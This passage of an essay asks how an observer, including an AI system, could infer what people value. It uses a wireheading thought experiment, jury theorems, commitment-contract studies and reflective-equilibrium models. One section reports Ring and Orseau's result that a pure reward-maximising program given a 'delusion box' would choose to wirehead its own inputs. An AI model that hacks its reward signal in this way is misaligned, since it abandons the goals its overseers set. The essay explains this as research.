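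The problem is the assumption that people's errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that errors can be linked even if people vote in secret and never speak to each other. All the jurors may have heard the same lying witness, or be sitting in the same stuffy room. Adding jurors helps only up to a point, because even a huge majority is no more reliable than the evidence and influences its members share.

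Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked out how a small chance of a badly run police line-up affects eyewitness evidence. In their example, a witness at a properly run line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. But there is a 1% chance that the police have run the line-up badly, for instance by choosing other men who look nothing like the culprit, and then each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether he is guilty or not.

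If the probability of guilt starts at 50%, it peaks after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Witnesses at a fair line-up should fail to identify even a guilty man about half the time, so a long run of witnesses who all pick him suggests that the line-up wasn't fair. Gunn and colleagues compare this to a rule in ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant went free if all his judges found him guilty.

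We can apply a simpler version of the argument to wireheading. Suppose there is a probability c that some shared bias would make nearly everyone refuse to wirehead, whatever they valued, and that without such a bias, large majorities are right. If it is false that most people value something more than reward, a large majority will refuse only if the bias exists, which has probability c. If it is true, the probability that a large majority will refuse is at most 1. So the likelihood ratio of the majority's refusal, as evidence for the claim that most people value something more than reward, is at most 1/c.

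If c is 20%, the likelihood ratio is 5, which would raise a prior of 50% to 83% but a prior of 10% only to 36%. If c is 50%, the ratio is 2, which would raise a prior of 10% only to 18%. The number of people who refuse doesn't change these figures.

Nobody knows what c is, but most people share some obvious influences. They have heard what heroin does to people, they are used to their lives, and they don't want a hole drilled in their skulls. De Brigard's experiment suggests that such influences matter, since many of his students chose to stay in the machine when told they were already living in it. That is some reason to put c well above 1%, but it doesn't show that a bias could make nearly everyone refuse. Other versions of the experience machine scenario didn't even produce large majorities against the machine.

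A smaller majority may be better evidence in one respect. If only 58% of people refuse, they can't have had a bias that would have made 95% refuse. But a weaker bias could still have turned a minority of 45% into a majority of 58%.

A more reliable way to reduce c is to ask people who don't share the influence. Patients who already have electrodes for Parkinson's disease have no operation to fear, so a few dozen refusals from them could be stronger evidence than another thousand from students. People who have never heard of heroin would be useful for the same reason, though they might be harder to find.

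### Other reasons to say no

If the surgeon finds out that Joan is terrified of brain surgery, he should treat her refusal as weaker evidence about whether she values her friends. Statisticians call this explaining away. When either of two things could have caused what we see, learning that one is present makes the other less likely. Wet grass suggests that it rained last night, but much less strongly once we learn that a neighbour left his sprinkler on.

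*We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* applies the idea to values. It describes someone who eats escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys them. When he hears that they are ant larvae, he feels disgusted and begins to think they aren't good. But he remembers that he feels disgusted whenever he imagines putting an insect in his mouth. Since that aversion would have produced the disgust anyway, he treats the disgust as weaker evidence of what he values.

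Suppose the surgeon initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Joan prefers her life to the current, and a 40% chance that she is terrified of brain surgery. Suppose these are unrelated, and that she would refuse if either were true and accept if neither were. Of 100 women like Joan, 50 would refuse because they preferred their lives, whether or not they were also terrified. Another 20 would refuse only because they were terrified. So once Joan refuses, the probability that she prefers her life is 50/70, or about 71%.

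If the surgeon then learns that she is terrified, the figure drops back to 50%, because a terrified woman would have refused whichever she preferred. If he learns that she isn't frightened at all, it rises to 100%. Real cases are less extreme. If terror would make only 60% of the women who prefer the current refuse, a terrified woman's refusal would still raise the probability from 50% to 63%.

The figure never drops below 50%. Her fear makes her refusal less informative, but it is not evidence that she wants the current. A sceptic would need some further reason to conclude that she secretly wants it.

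The surgeon can remove some of these other causes by changing the offer. If Joan also refused a helmet that produced the same bliss without surgery, fear of an operation could not explain that refusal. The strangeness of the idea is harder to remove, because she could get used to the current only by having it, and by then it might have changed what she wants.

The surgeon also can't remove her suspicion just by promising that the current is safe. A commenter on *Why No Wireheading?* argued that people don't believe such promises, and that their disbelief reflects good character. In ordinary life, people who watch films all day run out of money or feel guilty, so they learn to resist pleasures that seem to have no downside.

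But Joan's upbringing and her values can both explain her refusal. She may have learned as a girl to distrust easy pleasures and come to value self-control for its own sake. In that case, her upbringing caused her refusal by giving her that value. Another cause explains away the refusal as evidence of her values only if it would have made her refuse even if she didn't value self-control, as a fear of surgery would.

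It isn't always clear whether an attachment to the familiar, like Joan's, is a bias that makes her refuse a better life or a sign that she values the life she knows. The surgeon could ask whether she would like to be rid of the reactions behind her refusal. She might gladly take a pill that cured her fear of surgery but be appalled at one that cured her attachment to her ward and her friends. This would be a reason to treat the fear as a distortion and the attachment as part of what she values. It wouldn't be conclusive, since the man from the strict church would gladly have taken a pill that made him stop loving his friend.

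### What to believe before Joan answers

As the table shows, Joan's answer often matters less than the prior, and both sides of the forum argument thought the prior favoured them.

The commenter argued that any mind is a tiny part of the universe, so a mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to care only about what happened inside itself. The hypothesis that humans care only about their own reward therefore starts with a low probability, and the commenter thought muflax had given no reason to take it seriously.

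This argument proves too much. A toothache also happens in a tiny part of the universe, so by the same reasoning Joan almost certainly doesn't mind her own toothaches. Most possible minds presumably don't care about friendship either, or anything else people care about. The argument also requires a way of counting possible minds, and nobody has a good one. As muflax pointed out, human minds aren't a random sample of possible minds. They evolved, and we know something about how they learn.

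That knowledge was the basis of muflax's own prior, and computer science offers some support for it. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, analysed several kinds of idealised program, each with access to a "delusion box" that let it change its own inputs in any way. One of them was a reinforcement learner, a program that acts to get as much reward as possible. According to Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Ring and Orseau showed that such a program will choose to wirehead. He compares the box to the lever that Olds and Milner's rats pressed.

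The result is not surprising for a program whose only aim is reward, but humans could learn through reward without aiming at it. A girl whose parents praise her for telling the truth may grow up to tell it even when that means losing a job and nobody would have found out. She doesn't tell the truth to get praise, even though praise helped to make her honest. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* likewise treats human intelligence as the product of a kind of reinforcement learning, and then tries to show how that fits with thinking of people as agents with desires. So someone can accept muflax's account of how brains learn and still doubt that such a brain must always choose the electrode.

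Evolution gives a further reason for doubt. Tomasik argues that it tends to produce creatures that don't fake their own reward signals, presumably because an animal that could feel full without eating would soon starve. He adds that some creatures may be too stupid to work out how to fake the signal, while others may be clever enough to see that doing so would defeat their existing goals. He calls the argument speculative, and its obvious weakness is that none of our ancestors encountered an electrode, so natural selection had no chance to make people refuse one. As muflax put it, a crude design could have worked very well on the savannah and still fail in the face of advanced neuroscience.

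Simplicity was another part of muflax's case. We already know that people misread their own minds, but muflax thought it a large extra assumption that they also weigh up states of the world. But people do keep track of things they can't see or feel, which a second commenter traced back to learning to play peek-a-boo. A man who can predict that his daughter will be cold tomorrow needs little extra mental machinery to want her to be warm. We would also need a reason to think that people are misreading their own minds in this case.

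In the discussion with this second commenter, muflax raised a better objection. The paper-clip machine would turn down an electrode as calmly as an offer of staples, but many people are horrified by the idea of wireheading. Horror looks more like a gut reaction than a calculation about the world. However, the electrode would take away everyone Joan loves, and that prospect usually horrifies people whatever the cause. Her horror is roughly what we would expect if she cares about her friends, though disgust at having wires in her brain could also produce it. Later in the discussion, muflax admitted having dismissed the other view of human minds too easily.

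None of these arguments justifies a prior close to 0% or 100%. People who start far apart will stay far apart after hearing Joan. If one surgeon begins at 10% and another at 90%, a refusal with a likelihood ratio of 1.9 takes them to 17% and 94%. The first surgeon would need a ratio of 81 to reach 90%. Four independent refusals, each with a ratio of 3, would be just enough, but Joan can't provide them by saying no four times, because anything that misled her the first time would probably mislead her again.

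## What behaviour adds, and how the two levels can be combined

Joan could also act on what she says. Suppose she pays a solicitor to draw up a document that forbids the surgeon to operate on her, even if she comes back next year and begs for the electrode. The surgeon already accepts refusals, so the document protects her only against a change in what she wants. If people often do things like this, we may be able to detect their second-order preferences without relying on what they say.

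In a short talk called *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Charlie Steiner lists three ways a smoker might show a wish to quit. He might take a pill that would stop him smoking. He might feel and talk in the ways we associate with wanting to quit. Or, if he were training a very powerful AI system, he might change its code so that it didn't treat smoking as one of his real preferences. Steiner thinks these behaviours share a pattern that helps us predict and describe people, but have no common essence.

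A smoker could easily fit only part of the pattern, for instance by talking about quitting for twenty years while keeping the pill in a drawer. Anyone who defends the defining claim would then have the awkward task of saying which of the signs counts. Someone who defends only the evidential claim can treat each sign as a separate piece of evidence.

### Wishing to like something

Psychologists use the term "desired attitude" for an opinion that a person wishes she held. A shopper may like Walmart because it is cheap but wish she disliked it because of how it treats its workers. A man on a diet may wish he liked kale.

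*Desired attitudes guide actual attitude change* (Vaughan-Johnston, Fabrigar and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study of people who expected to drink coffee. The more they wished to like coffee, the more sweetener and creamer they added, whereas people who already liked it added less. The wish therefore affected their behaviour separately from the liking. The researchers couldn't have told someone who wished she liked coffee from someone with a sweet tooth by behaviour alone, so they also had to ask people about their wishes.

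Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues tested whether wanting to like or dislike someone can change how much a person likes them. They gave 324 Canadian students, and later 700 American ones, an interview with an invented politician. It mentioned her political experience and her smoking, but not her political views. The students wrote down three positive and three negative thoughts about her and rated her. Half then learned that she shared their politics, and half that she didn't. All the students rated her again and said how they would like to feel about her. Finally, they reviewed their earlier thoughts, judged how likeable, certain and clear each one was, and rated her a third time.

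The students learned nothing new about the politician between the second and third ratings. Even so, in five sets of data, the attitude people wished for predicted how their actual attitude later changed. The effect may well be modest, since in earlier studies by Kenneth DeMarree and others, desired attitudes had an average correlation of only 0.19 with what people did to pursue them.

A student's wish might also predict her third rating without having changed anything. The second rating used a single question, while the third used eight, so a student who says she would like to dislike the politician may already dislike her slightly more than one question can show. The coffee study is less open to this objection, since wishing to like coffee and actually liking it had opposite effects.

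If wishes do affect attitudes, Joan's wish to keep caring about her friends may be part of the reason she still cares about them. In that case, the surgeon couldn't treat the wish and the caring as independent evidence.

Behaviour can also lag behind a person's considered view. A workaholic may decide in his twenties that hard work matters, and by his forties he opens his laptop on Sundays out of habit. If he now wishes he wanted to play with his children instead, an observer who judged only by his behaviour would credit him with values he no longer holds.

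### Betting against a future cigarette

A person can wish for different preferences without giving anything up, so economists look for people who will give something up to act on that wish. In a commitment contract, a person agrees to lose money or options if he gives in to some temptation, and he gains nothing financially if he resists it. Someone who expects to do later what he now thinks best has no reason to sign one.

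Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a contract of this kind with a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. The bank's staff approached people they saw smoking in the street. To join, a smoker opened an account with at least 50 pesos, about one US dollar. The account paid no interest, and for six months he could deposit money but not withdraw it. The staff encouraged him to deposit what he would normally spend on cigarettes, and usually came each week to collect it. After six months he was due to take a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned his money if he passed, and gave it to charity if he failed or refused the test.

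Of the smokers offered the contract, 11% signed. They risked an average of 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income. The researchers had chosen at random who would receive the offer, so they could compare everyone who received it with a control group. The offer raised the share of people who passed the six-month test by about 3 percentage points.

A smoker could pass that test by abstaining for a few days, so the researchers gave a surprise test at 12 months, with no money at stake. The quit rate was still 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points higher among people who had received the offer. In the control group, about 9% to 15% had quit, depending on what the researchers assumed about people they couldn't test.

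The three-point effect is an average over everyone who received the offer, and nearly nine out of ten of them never signed. If the offer did nothing for those people, the contract must have helped about 27 of every 100 signers. Even so, 66% of signers failed to quit.

Signing the contract looks like good evidence that a smoker wants his desire to quit to determine what he does, which Frankfurt would call a second-order volition. It is weaker evidence that he wants to be rid of the craving, because the contract, like the locked cupboard, does not remove it. To find out whether he minds the craving itself, someone would have to test whether he would buy a pill that removed it without improving his health.

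The wishes of the people who signed and failed are harder to infer. They may have overestimated their willpower, or known the odds and thought an honest attempt was worth the money. Giné and colleagues found that people who failed had made fewer and smaller deposits after opening the account. The amount a smoker risks may therefore be a better sign of how much he wants to quit than his signature, although some people may have stopped depositing because they expected to lose the money.

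The 89% who declined may have wanted to quit as much as those who accepted, since someone who has failed to quit six times has good reason not to bet on a seventh attempt.

### Paying to go to the gym, and paying to stay away

People may also sign a contract simply because someone has offered it to them. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Who Chooses Commitment?* with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. They offered each member a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if the member went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks, and made the same offer with targets of 8 and 16 visits. The share who chose the contract was 64% for 8 visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16.

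The researchers also offered the reverse, a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if the member went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% chose the conditional payment. Nearly half of the people who had chosen to receive $80 only if they went at least 12 times also chose to receive it only if they went fewer than 12 times.

A member might want a push to go more often, or conceivably one to go less often, but it is hard to see why anyone would want both. Yet people who took one kind of contract were more likely to take the other. They don't seem to have misread the offers. Members who expected to go often thought themselves more likely to meet the terms of the "more" contracts and less likely to meet those of the "fewer" contracts. When the researchers excluded people who had failed checks of attention and understanding, demand for the "fewer" contracts fell only from 31%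 to 30%.

Carrera and colleagues think that many members misjudged what the contracts were worth to them, or felt some pressure to accept an unfamiliar offer. They also used another measure of members' wish to go more often. Suppose a member expects to visit eight times and learns that the gym will pay her an extra dollar per visit. If she isn't worried about her willpower, the change is worth about $8 to her. If she would pay $10 for it, the other $2 suggests that she wants the money to make her go more often. On average, members valued each extra visit they expected to make at $1.78 on top of the payment itself.

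This looks more like a price for a second-order preference than a signature does, at least for the group as a whole, but it measures individuals poorly. The average correlation between members' figures at different payment levels was only 0.17, and about a third of the figures, taken literally, implied that people wanted to go less often.

Members who put a high price on changing their behaviour were hardly more likely to choose a "more" contract. Someone one standard deviation above the average on this measure was only about 3 percentage points more likely to choose one. For the 12-visit contract, this would mean a rise from 49% to 52%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. Noise in the price measure may be part of the reason, but the price was much more strongly related to other signs that people knew their willpower was weak.

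Signing was more clearly related to overconfidence, as members who overestimated how often they would go were more likely to choose the "more" contracts. When the researchers showed some members how often they had been going, and told them that people at this gym tended to overestimate their visits, fewer of them signed. The same information made them put a higher price on changing their behaviour. They apparently understood better both that they needed a push and that they might miss the target and lose the $80.

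The contracts increased gym visits, but this doesn't show that the people who signed wanted to be pushed. In one part of the experiment, where researchers assigned contracts mostly at random, the 12-visit contract added about 3.5 visits for members who had asked for it and about 4 for members who hadn't. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the average person who chose it ended up about $19 worse off, judged by their own long-run preferences.

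The smokers' signatures are probably better evidence than the gym members'. The smokers risked their own money, and Carrera and colleagues note that fewer people sign when they have to risk their own money. But nobody in Mindanao offered smokers a contract that paid out only if they kept smoking, so we don't know how many would have signed that as well.

Practice may also help people judge whether they need a commitment contract. Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan found that data-entry workers with self-control problems were more likely than others to choose such contracts, but only after using them repeatedly.

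Joan's document needs the same test. Her solicitor could offer her a second document that requires the surgeon to operate next year even if she has changed her mind and refuses. If she signs both, he has probably learned that she signs what she is given, rather than what she values.

### The same behaviour from opposite values

When a member signs two contradictory contracts, we say she made a mistake, not that she has contradictory wishes. That judgement relies on an assumption about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask how much an observer could work out without any such assumption. They had in mind AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any observer.

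They divide a person into two parts. The "reward function" gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person values it. The "planner" turns those values into behaviour and includes all her habits, biases and mistakes. The observer in their argument already knows what the person would do in every situation, so he can't learn more by watching her longer.

Even this observer can't work out what Joan values. For any behaviour and any values, some planner would produce that behaviour from those values. To prove this, we need only suppose that the person would behave the same way whatever she valued. Each row of this table fits everything Joan does, including her refusal of the electrode and her Sundays with friends.

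| What Joan values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Her friends more than the current | She usually picks what she values more |
| The current more than her friends | She usually picks what she values less |
| Nothing at all | She would act this way whatever she valued |
| Doing exactly what she does at each moment | She always picks what she values most at that moment |

The reversal in the second row works for any person. Let R be what Joan values, p the way she chooses, and π her behaviour, so that p(R) = π. Let −p be the opposite way of choosing, which treats all values as their negatives, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). If we reverse both her values and her way of choosing, the minus signs cancel and her behaviour stays the same: (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. So a Joan who loves the current and reliably does the opposite of what she wants behaves exactly like a Joan who loves her friends.

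Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations, does not rule out the strange rows, though most people would dismiss them as needlessly complicated. They measure how complicated something is by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a description of it. We can work out Joan's behaviour from any complete account of her values and way of choosing, so no such account can be much simpler than her behaviour alone. The account on which she values nothing is hardly more complicated than that, because it consists of her behaviour and a note that her values make no difference.

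The sensible account has to contain more, such as how far her fear of surgery sways her and when she gives in to a second helping. Psychologists know that reminding people of an irrelevant number changes what they will pay. A full account of someone would have to include how strongly this affects her, and why it changes what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine. Adding only two minus signs turns the sensible account into its opposite, so the two are about equally simple.

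This argument has some gaps. Which program is shortest depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible account took a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that the sensible account is longer than the degenerate ones. But the reversal doesn't depend on that conjecture, and it is a serious problem by itself, because an observer who can't tell whether Joan loves the current or hates it can hardly claim to know her values.

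Appealing to evolution doesn't help much. Natural selection works through what animals do, and two animals that behaved identically in every situation would survive and reproduce equally well.

The argument gives no reason to think Joan secretly loves the current. People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable choice. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone could not have produced them.

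### Which assumption to add

Second-order preferences could supply the missing assumption. We could treat a person's smoking as a failure to choose what he values if he wishes he weren't moved by his craving, and as evidence of what he values if he has no such wish. This fits how people usually talk about addiction, and it would let an observer distinguish some mistakes from choices that reflect values.

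However, the observer can learn about the wish only from more behaviour. A woman who always did the opposite of what she wanted would presumably also say she wanted the opposite. She would tell the surgeon that she didn't want the current, sign the solicitor's document, and look horrified at the electrode. To rule out this possibility, we have to assume that what people say about their wants is usually closer to the truth than to its opposite.

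The likelihood ratios for Joan's refusal also relied on this assumption, because they were calculated using a positive correlation between what people want and what they say. If the correlation were −0.3, her refusal would count in favour of the current. Almost nobody doubts that the correlation is positive, but this can't be discovered from behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that we can simply rely on people's judgements about their own choices. They cite a study in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. In another, by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle involving gambles, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued with them. People also tend not to notice their own biases. Their judgements still have some value, but an observer who relies on them has to decide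 which ones to use, and that decision also requires an assumption.

We could also look at what happens in the brain. The theorem covers only behaviour, and two brains that produce the same behaviour can work very differently. If Joan imagines the ward with her and without her, and her brain marks one picture as better, perhaps that is her preference, whatever she then does. This seems much more natural than the reversed account. But counting such comparisons as her preferences is still a choice, and it works only if we can tell which picture her brain marked as better without already knowing what she wanted.

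### Letting wishes change the weights

Stuart Armstrong took this approach in 2019, when he proposed a way of combining all of a person's preferences into a single utility function, which would score every possible outcome by how well it suited that person. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), an AI system would do most of the inferring, and people would supply the right assumptions and definitions and the method for combining the preferences.

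The process starts with what Armstrong calls partial preferences. In each one, a person compares two situations that differ in a single respect, such as being rich or poor, or taking the dark alley or the main road. Each preference has a weight that reflects how strongly the person feels. To collect enough preferences, the system would have to ask the person questions or work out how she would answer them. The questions have to be simple, because a long chain of them could lead someone to adopt preferences she never had.

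The system then groups similar preferences, extends them to new situations, and adds them up according to their weights. Second-order preferences adjust these weights. If a man wants to be more generous, his wish increases the weight of his generous preferences and reduces the weight of his selfish ones. The wish has its own weight, so a vague wish need not outweigh a powerful love. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), which Armstrong co-wrote, likewise holds that a weak second-order preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one.

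Some wishes are about the method itself. A philosopher might want simple principles to count for more, or higher-order wishes to count for more than lower-order ones. Armstrong lets such wishes adjust the method, but he starts from a fixed default and ranks the wishes so that each can affect only those below it. Otherwise a wish for simplicity, which is itself a simple preference, could keep increasing its own weight.

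*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot has some muddled preferences about objects on a conveyor belt, but the procedure deletes them because the robot has a stronger second-order preference that only the bins should matter. The robot also has a second-order preference that eggs and cubes should count equally, which is only strong enough to bring them closer to equal. Second-order preferences can therefore influence the result without always deciding it.

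How much influence we give a person's preferences about his own preferences can make a great difference. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a smoker's preference for smoking has a weight of 5 and his preference for health has a weight of 3. If nothing else matters, he should smoke. Now suppose he also wishes he didn't want to smoke, and this wish reduces the weight of smoking to 5(1 − k), where k is a number from 0 to 1. Health outweighs smoking when k is greater than 0.4. For example, smoking still outweighs health by 3.5 to 3 when k is 0.3, but health outweighs smoking by 3 to 2.5 when k is 0.5.

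The smoker's cravings, his concern for his health and his wish are the same in both cases, so whoever sets k decides the verdict on what he values. A doctor might choose 0.6 and a cigarette company 0.1, and both could claim to have taken his second-order preferences into account.

Letting the smoker set k himself seems fairer, but the verdict then depends on how we use his answer. Suppose he rates his wish at 3 out of 10. If we treat this as a k of 0.3, he should smoke. If we treat it as a weight of 3 and subtract it from the weight of smoking, that leaves 2, and he should quit. Asking him which rule he prefers would give us another second-order preference, and we would need a rule for using that as well.

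We could try to measure k from what he does, for example from how much he would risk on a contract like the one in Mindanao. But the gym study makes this look unpromising for any one person, because the same method would imply that many of the members want their desire to exercise to count both for more and for less.

The calculation may also count his health twice. If he wishes he didn't crave cigarettes only because they are bad for him, his concern for his health is already counted through that wish and should not get a further 3 points of its own. One way to correct this is to ask how much he would mind the craving if cigarettes were harmless. If he wouldn't mind it at all, k should be 0. His concern for his health would then count only once, and the smoking would outweigh it, however strongly he says he wishes the craving away.

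A high k can do serious harm when a wish rests on a false belief. The man from the strict church desperately wishes he didn't love his friend, so a procedure that let strong wishes set k would give his love almost no weight. Armstrong's partial answer is to have the system correct mistaken beliefs, so that a man who wants to date someone because he wrongly thinks it will make him happy counts as wanting to be happy. But to do this for the man from the church, the system would need to know whether the church was wrong.

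Armstrong would also give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, because people have no experience of them and their usual concepts may not fit. This would discount Joan's refusal of a lifetime in bliss, but not her ordinary wish to see her friends on Sunday. A system that gave that wish full weight could still conclude that she should refuse.

### People with few wishes about their wishes

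All this assumes that people have second-order preferences to collect. Most people can say whether they would like to lose a bad habit, but few have considered whether their wish to lose it should count for more than their wish to be spontaneous. When two of their values clash, they may decide based on how they feel that day or what their friends think. On this view, a system that asked for higher-order preferences would mostly get answers people made up on the spot.

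Franklin and colleagues accept much of this. They note that people often resolve conflicts between their preferences inconsistently, depending on their surroundings and how someone presents the issue. But they add that people also seem to want their moral views to be consistent, which is itself a higher-order preference. If so, people may have a few general wishes about their preferences and very few detailed ones. We could learn from these wishes that a smoker wants to quit, but not whether k is 0.3 or 0.5.

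Some general wishes would even obstruct the procedure. A commenter on *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, a short post about tastes that change from day to day, suggests that many people strongly want to be free to follow whims they can't explain. It isn't obvious how a utility function could accommodate a woman's wish that nobody, including herself, should be able to predict what she will want on Saturday. The commenter also expects a fair amount of real inconsistency among people's second-order preferences.

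Looking for weights at all may be a mistake. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences don't capture the rich meaning of human values, and that a utility function ignores the possibility that some values have no common scale. If Joan says that leaving her patients would be a betrayal, she tells the surgeon why she ranks the ward above the clinic. He can infer from this reason that she might accept the electrode after she retires, which he couldn't infer from a weight of 5 for the ward.

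Someone who wanted to know what Joan values could therefore ask her for reasons like this one instead of inferring weights from her choices, and so avoid choosing k. But her reasons are self-reports, and she could be as wrong about them as the stocking shoppers were about theirs. She may also never have thought of it as a betrayal until the surgeon asked, and might describe it differently after thinking about it for a week.

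## Testing a preference by reflection

Suppose the surgeon gives Joan a week to think. She then tells him that leaving her patients would indeed be a betrayal, and that she still refuses. Most people would give this answer more weight than the one she gave on the spot, because she has had time to notice mistakes. But people can talk themselves into things in a week, so it matters how she thought about it.

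### Principles and cases

Reflective equilibrium is the best-known account of how such thinking should go. Beisbart and Brun (2024) write in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* that Nelson Goodman first proposed it to explain how we justify rules of inference, and that John Rawls later named it and brought it into ethics. Goodman thought that we test rules and particular inferences against each other, changing a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept and giving up an inference if it breaks a rule we aren't willing to change.

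Rawls started from judgements that a person makes calmly and confidently, which he called considered judgements. He left out judgements people make when they are frightened or stand to gain. A refusal that Joan blurted out while picturing the drill would therefore not count, but one she still stood by at home on Thursday might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that considered judgements can be general as well as particular. A principle is a proposed summary of these judgements, which are the views a person actually holds.

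Suppose Joan has always accepted the principle "Only how my life feels matters to me." Whenever she asked herself why she wanted a holiday or a better flat, the reason seemed to be how it would make her feel. She also believes that the current would feel better than anything else. The principle and this belief together imply that she should accept the electrode, but she refuses it.

To decide what to give up, she needs other cases. She might ask whether she would mind if her friends mocked her behind her back and she never found out. If she would, she has a reason, unrelated to the electrodes, to doubt the principle. She could replace it with the principle that both her feelings and her friends matter, which would be consistent with her refusal.

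Alternatively, she might find that she wouldn't mind the secret mockery, and that most of her reluctance disappears when she imagines a helmet instead of an electrode. She might then keep the principle and conclude that she had refused because she was afraid of surgery.

Norman Daniels argued that people should also consider background theories, such as what they know about psychology, and called the result wide reflective equilibrium. If Joan thinks the current must be wonderful because patients keep pressing the button, Berridge's work on wanting and liking gives her a reason to doubt it. She might then find that her principle never required her to accept.

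A person stops reflecting when she no longer wants to change a judgement to keep a principle, or a principle to keep a judgement. Her conclusion is provisional, since a friend could raise a new case the next day that makes her start again.

### A model of one person's reflection

Critics complain that this description is too vague to guide anyone. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) respond by turning the procedure into rules that a computer can follow. They give the program a list of sentences and specify which ones imply which. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her theory is a set of principles chosen from the same list.

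The program scores each combination of commitments and theory on three measures. Account is how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply a lot. Faithfulness is how far the person has kept her original commitments, and she loses nothing by adding new ones. The total score is

Z = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness,

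where the three weights add up to 1. In the main examples they are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.1.

The program holds the commitments fixed and finds the theory with the highest score. Then it holds that theory fixed and finds the commitments with the highest score. It repeats both steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and that the process always ends.

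Their examples use seven sentences with no content, only logical connections. We can fill them in with Joan's problem.

| Principle | What it implies | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Only how my life feels matters to me | Pain matters to me; two lives that feel the same are equally good for me; a betrayal I never discover doesn't matter to me | I should refuse the current |
| My feelings and my friends both matter, and my friends matter more | Pain matters to me; I should refuse the current; I want my friends to do well after I die | A betrayal I never discover doesn't matter to me |

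Suppose Joan starts with neither principle but accepts all five of the particular sentences, including that she should refuse. She can then end up in either of two equally good positions. In one, she adopts the principle about feelings, accepts the current and no longer has a view about her friends' lives after her death. In the other, she adopts the principle about friends, keeps her refusal and decides that an undiscovered betrayal would matter after all. Which position she reaches depends on how the program chooses between theories with equal scores, which it does at random.

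If Joan instead starts out thinking she should accept the current, there is only one best result, the principle about feelings. In the earlier case, her refusal made another result possible.

Beisbart and colleagues' two remaining examples lead to the same result. One person starts with only the three sentences that follow from the principle about feelings. She adopts the principle and concludes that she should take the current, although she had no opinion about it before. The other starts with the same three sentences and the principle about friends, which contradicts one of them. She ends up dropping that principle, because the rest of her beliefs fit together more easily without it.

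Three of the four starting points therefore lead to the same result, and the fourth may too. This shows how a sincere commitment can be rejected because too few other commitments support it. It isn't an argument for caring only about feelings, since the program could just as easily have favoured friends if it had been given different sentences.

The result also depends on the weights. In these examples faithfulness counts for only a tenth of the score, so the program readily drops an original commitment for a simpler theory. Richard Brandt objected that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, and Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weight given to faithfulness. Nobody has settled what that weight should be, and whoever sets it has much the same power over Joan's result as whoever sets k in Armstrong's method.

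Beisbart and colleagues also ran the program on 500 random sets of starting commitments, and in 95% of cases it found the highest score possible from that starting point. When they varied the weights instead, it did so in 88% of cases. These figures suggest that a person who follows the procedure will usually do about as well as she can by her own standards, but not that two people will agree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modeled a community in which every member was sure to reach an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly difficult to get the members to settle on a small number of equilibria.

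### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Economists have tested what people do when their choices conflict with a principle they accept. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. Under one rule, if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose A over C. Under another, if you choose A when B and C are also available, you should still choose A when C is removed. Participants could let a rule make a choice for them, and their payment might depend on that choice. On average, about 85% accepted each of the six standard rules. Accepting a rule is close to having a second-order preference, since it is a wish about how one's preferences should fit together.

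The participants then chose between lotteries in questions designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. People who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't. Finally, the researchers showed participants each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted, and let them change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

The researchers also offered an opposite of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose C over A", to see whether people would accept any rule they were shown. Later they ran a shorter version online with 500 people and a single rule, independence. It requires that if you prefer one lottery to another, you still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third lottery.

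| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

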